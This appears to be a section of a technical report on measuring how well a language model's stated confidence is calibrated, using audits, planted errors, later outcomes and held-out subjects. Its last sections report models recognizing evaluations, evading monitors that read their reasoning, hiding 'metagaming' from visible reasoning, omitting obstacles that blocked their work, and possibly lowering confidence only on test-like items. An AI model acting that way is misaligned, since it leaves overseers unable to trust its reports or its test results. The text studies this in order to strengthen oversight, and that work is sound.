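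The method assumes that the audited claims are a random sample of the claims in question and that the auditors are right. It does not assume that the judge's mistakes are independent of the model's, which was the weak assumption in estimating error rates from agreement. If the judge and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the correction from the audits accounts for this.

Reusing last month's audits on a new model breaks the first assumption. The older correction can then have an advantage. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected estimate can stay unbiased when the audited data differ from the new data, if the judge's error rates on true claims and on false claims stay the same and only the share of true claims changes. Judges make different errors on different models, so a small new audit is safer.

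### Planting errors

When a solution is too advanced for any available auditor to judge, a researcher can make some of its claims false on purpose. For example, the researcher can change a number copied from the question, such as 2/5 to 3/5. The changed step is certainly wrong, whether or not the other steps are right, so the researcher can check whether the model's confidence falls.

Planting errors measures how often the model detects them, but not its calibration, because the researcher chose how many there are. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of at least 0.9 to 30% of planted errors and to 90% of claims known to be true. If 5% of its ordinary claims are false, then 98% of its claims at 0.9 or above are true. If 30% are false, only 88% are. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as easy to detect as natural ones. A copied number that contradicts the question is probably much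 easier to detect than a plausible mistake the model made itself.

Planted errors also help check the auditors. If the auditors miss 3 of 20, their labels probably overstate how many claims are true, and differences of a few percentage points are too small to rely on.

### Waiting for the answer

Some claims can be checked by waiting for the outcome. If a model predicts that clearing the cache will stop the crashes, the engineers will know by the end of the week whether it was right. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers.

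OpenAI uses Bio-Probe to explore whether models could help researchers choose hypotheses. Bio-Probe would be much too small to measure calibration. If 80% of the predictions were right, the standard error would be 9 percentage points, or 11 if results from the same academic were correlated at 0.3.

The decision to record an outcome must not depend on what the outcome is. If a model writes that a change won't affect other users, a complaint proves it wrong, but users can be affected without complaining. A record made from complaints would contain only false claims. Lehmann describes a similar problem in which an adviser estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy but can collect payment only if the firm survives, so the adviser does best to report no risk.

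Claims that later events settle are evidence of a model's calibration on other claims only if the two kinds are similar. Those settled within a week are mostly concrete predictions, while many doubtful steps in a reasoning trace are explanations or interpretations that no later event will test.

### Borrowing labels from other subjects

Calibration measured on algebra and code may not carry over to subjects without labels. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on the questions it trained on and 0.21 elsewhere, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge became overconfident on hard problems.

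Researchers can test the assumption by treating some of the labels they have as missing. With ten labelled subjects, they would fit the confidences on nine, measure calibration on the tenth, and repeat until each subject has been held out once. If the calibration error is small every time, it may well be small on an eleventh subject too. But ten successes in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about a quarter.

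That calculation treats the eleventh subject as a random draw from the same collection, but subjects without labels are often harder, vaguer or newer than those with them. A tougher test is to fit on the easiest claims and measure calibration on the hardest ones that experts can still check. If calibration gets steadily worse with difficulty, there is little reason to expect it to improve on claims too hard for experts to check.

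### Models that recognize tests

These measurements apply to ordinary use only if a model states its confidence the same way there as it does in a test. Recent models make this doubtful. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this finding and another, that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

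The problem had already affected how people interpreted tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Transformer, the evaluation group Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because it recognized the tests so often. OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

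These findings concern misbehaviour, and nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra gives different probabilities when it recognizes a test. But a model could learn to give lower probabilities on anything that resembles a test than it does elsewhere. Planted errors and benchmark questions are especially easy to recognize as tests.

Random audits of ordinary work are much harder for a model to recognize than a separate test set if the auditors draw the sample after the model has finished. When the model writes a claim, nothing marks it as one of the 1% that they will check. This is a strong reason to prefer random audits, even if the test set has better labels. But the protection covers only the kinds of claim that auditors can judge, so a model could still learn that people check its algebra and never its explanations of server crashes.

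Researchers could also compare calibration between traces that mention being tested and traces that don't. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about grading or oversight "metagaming", and warns that it may not stay visible in the written reasoning as training goes on. A trace that never mentions being tested is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test.

Checking a sample of claims can't reveal what a model leaves out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In a trace with such an omission, every claim could be true and the model's confidence perfectly calibrated. To catch the omission, an auditor has to compare the trace with a record of what happened, which takes longer than checking the claims.
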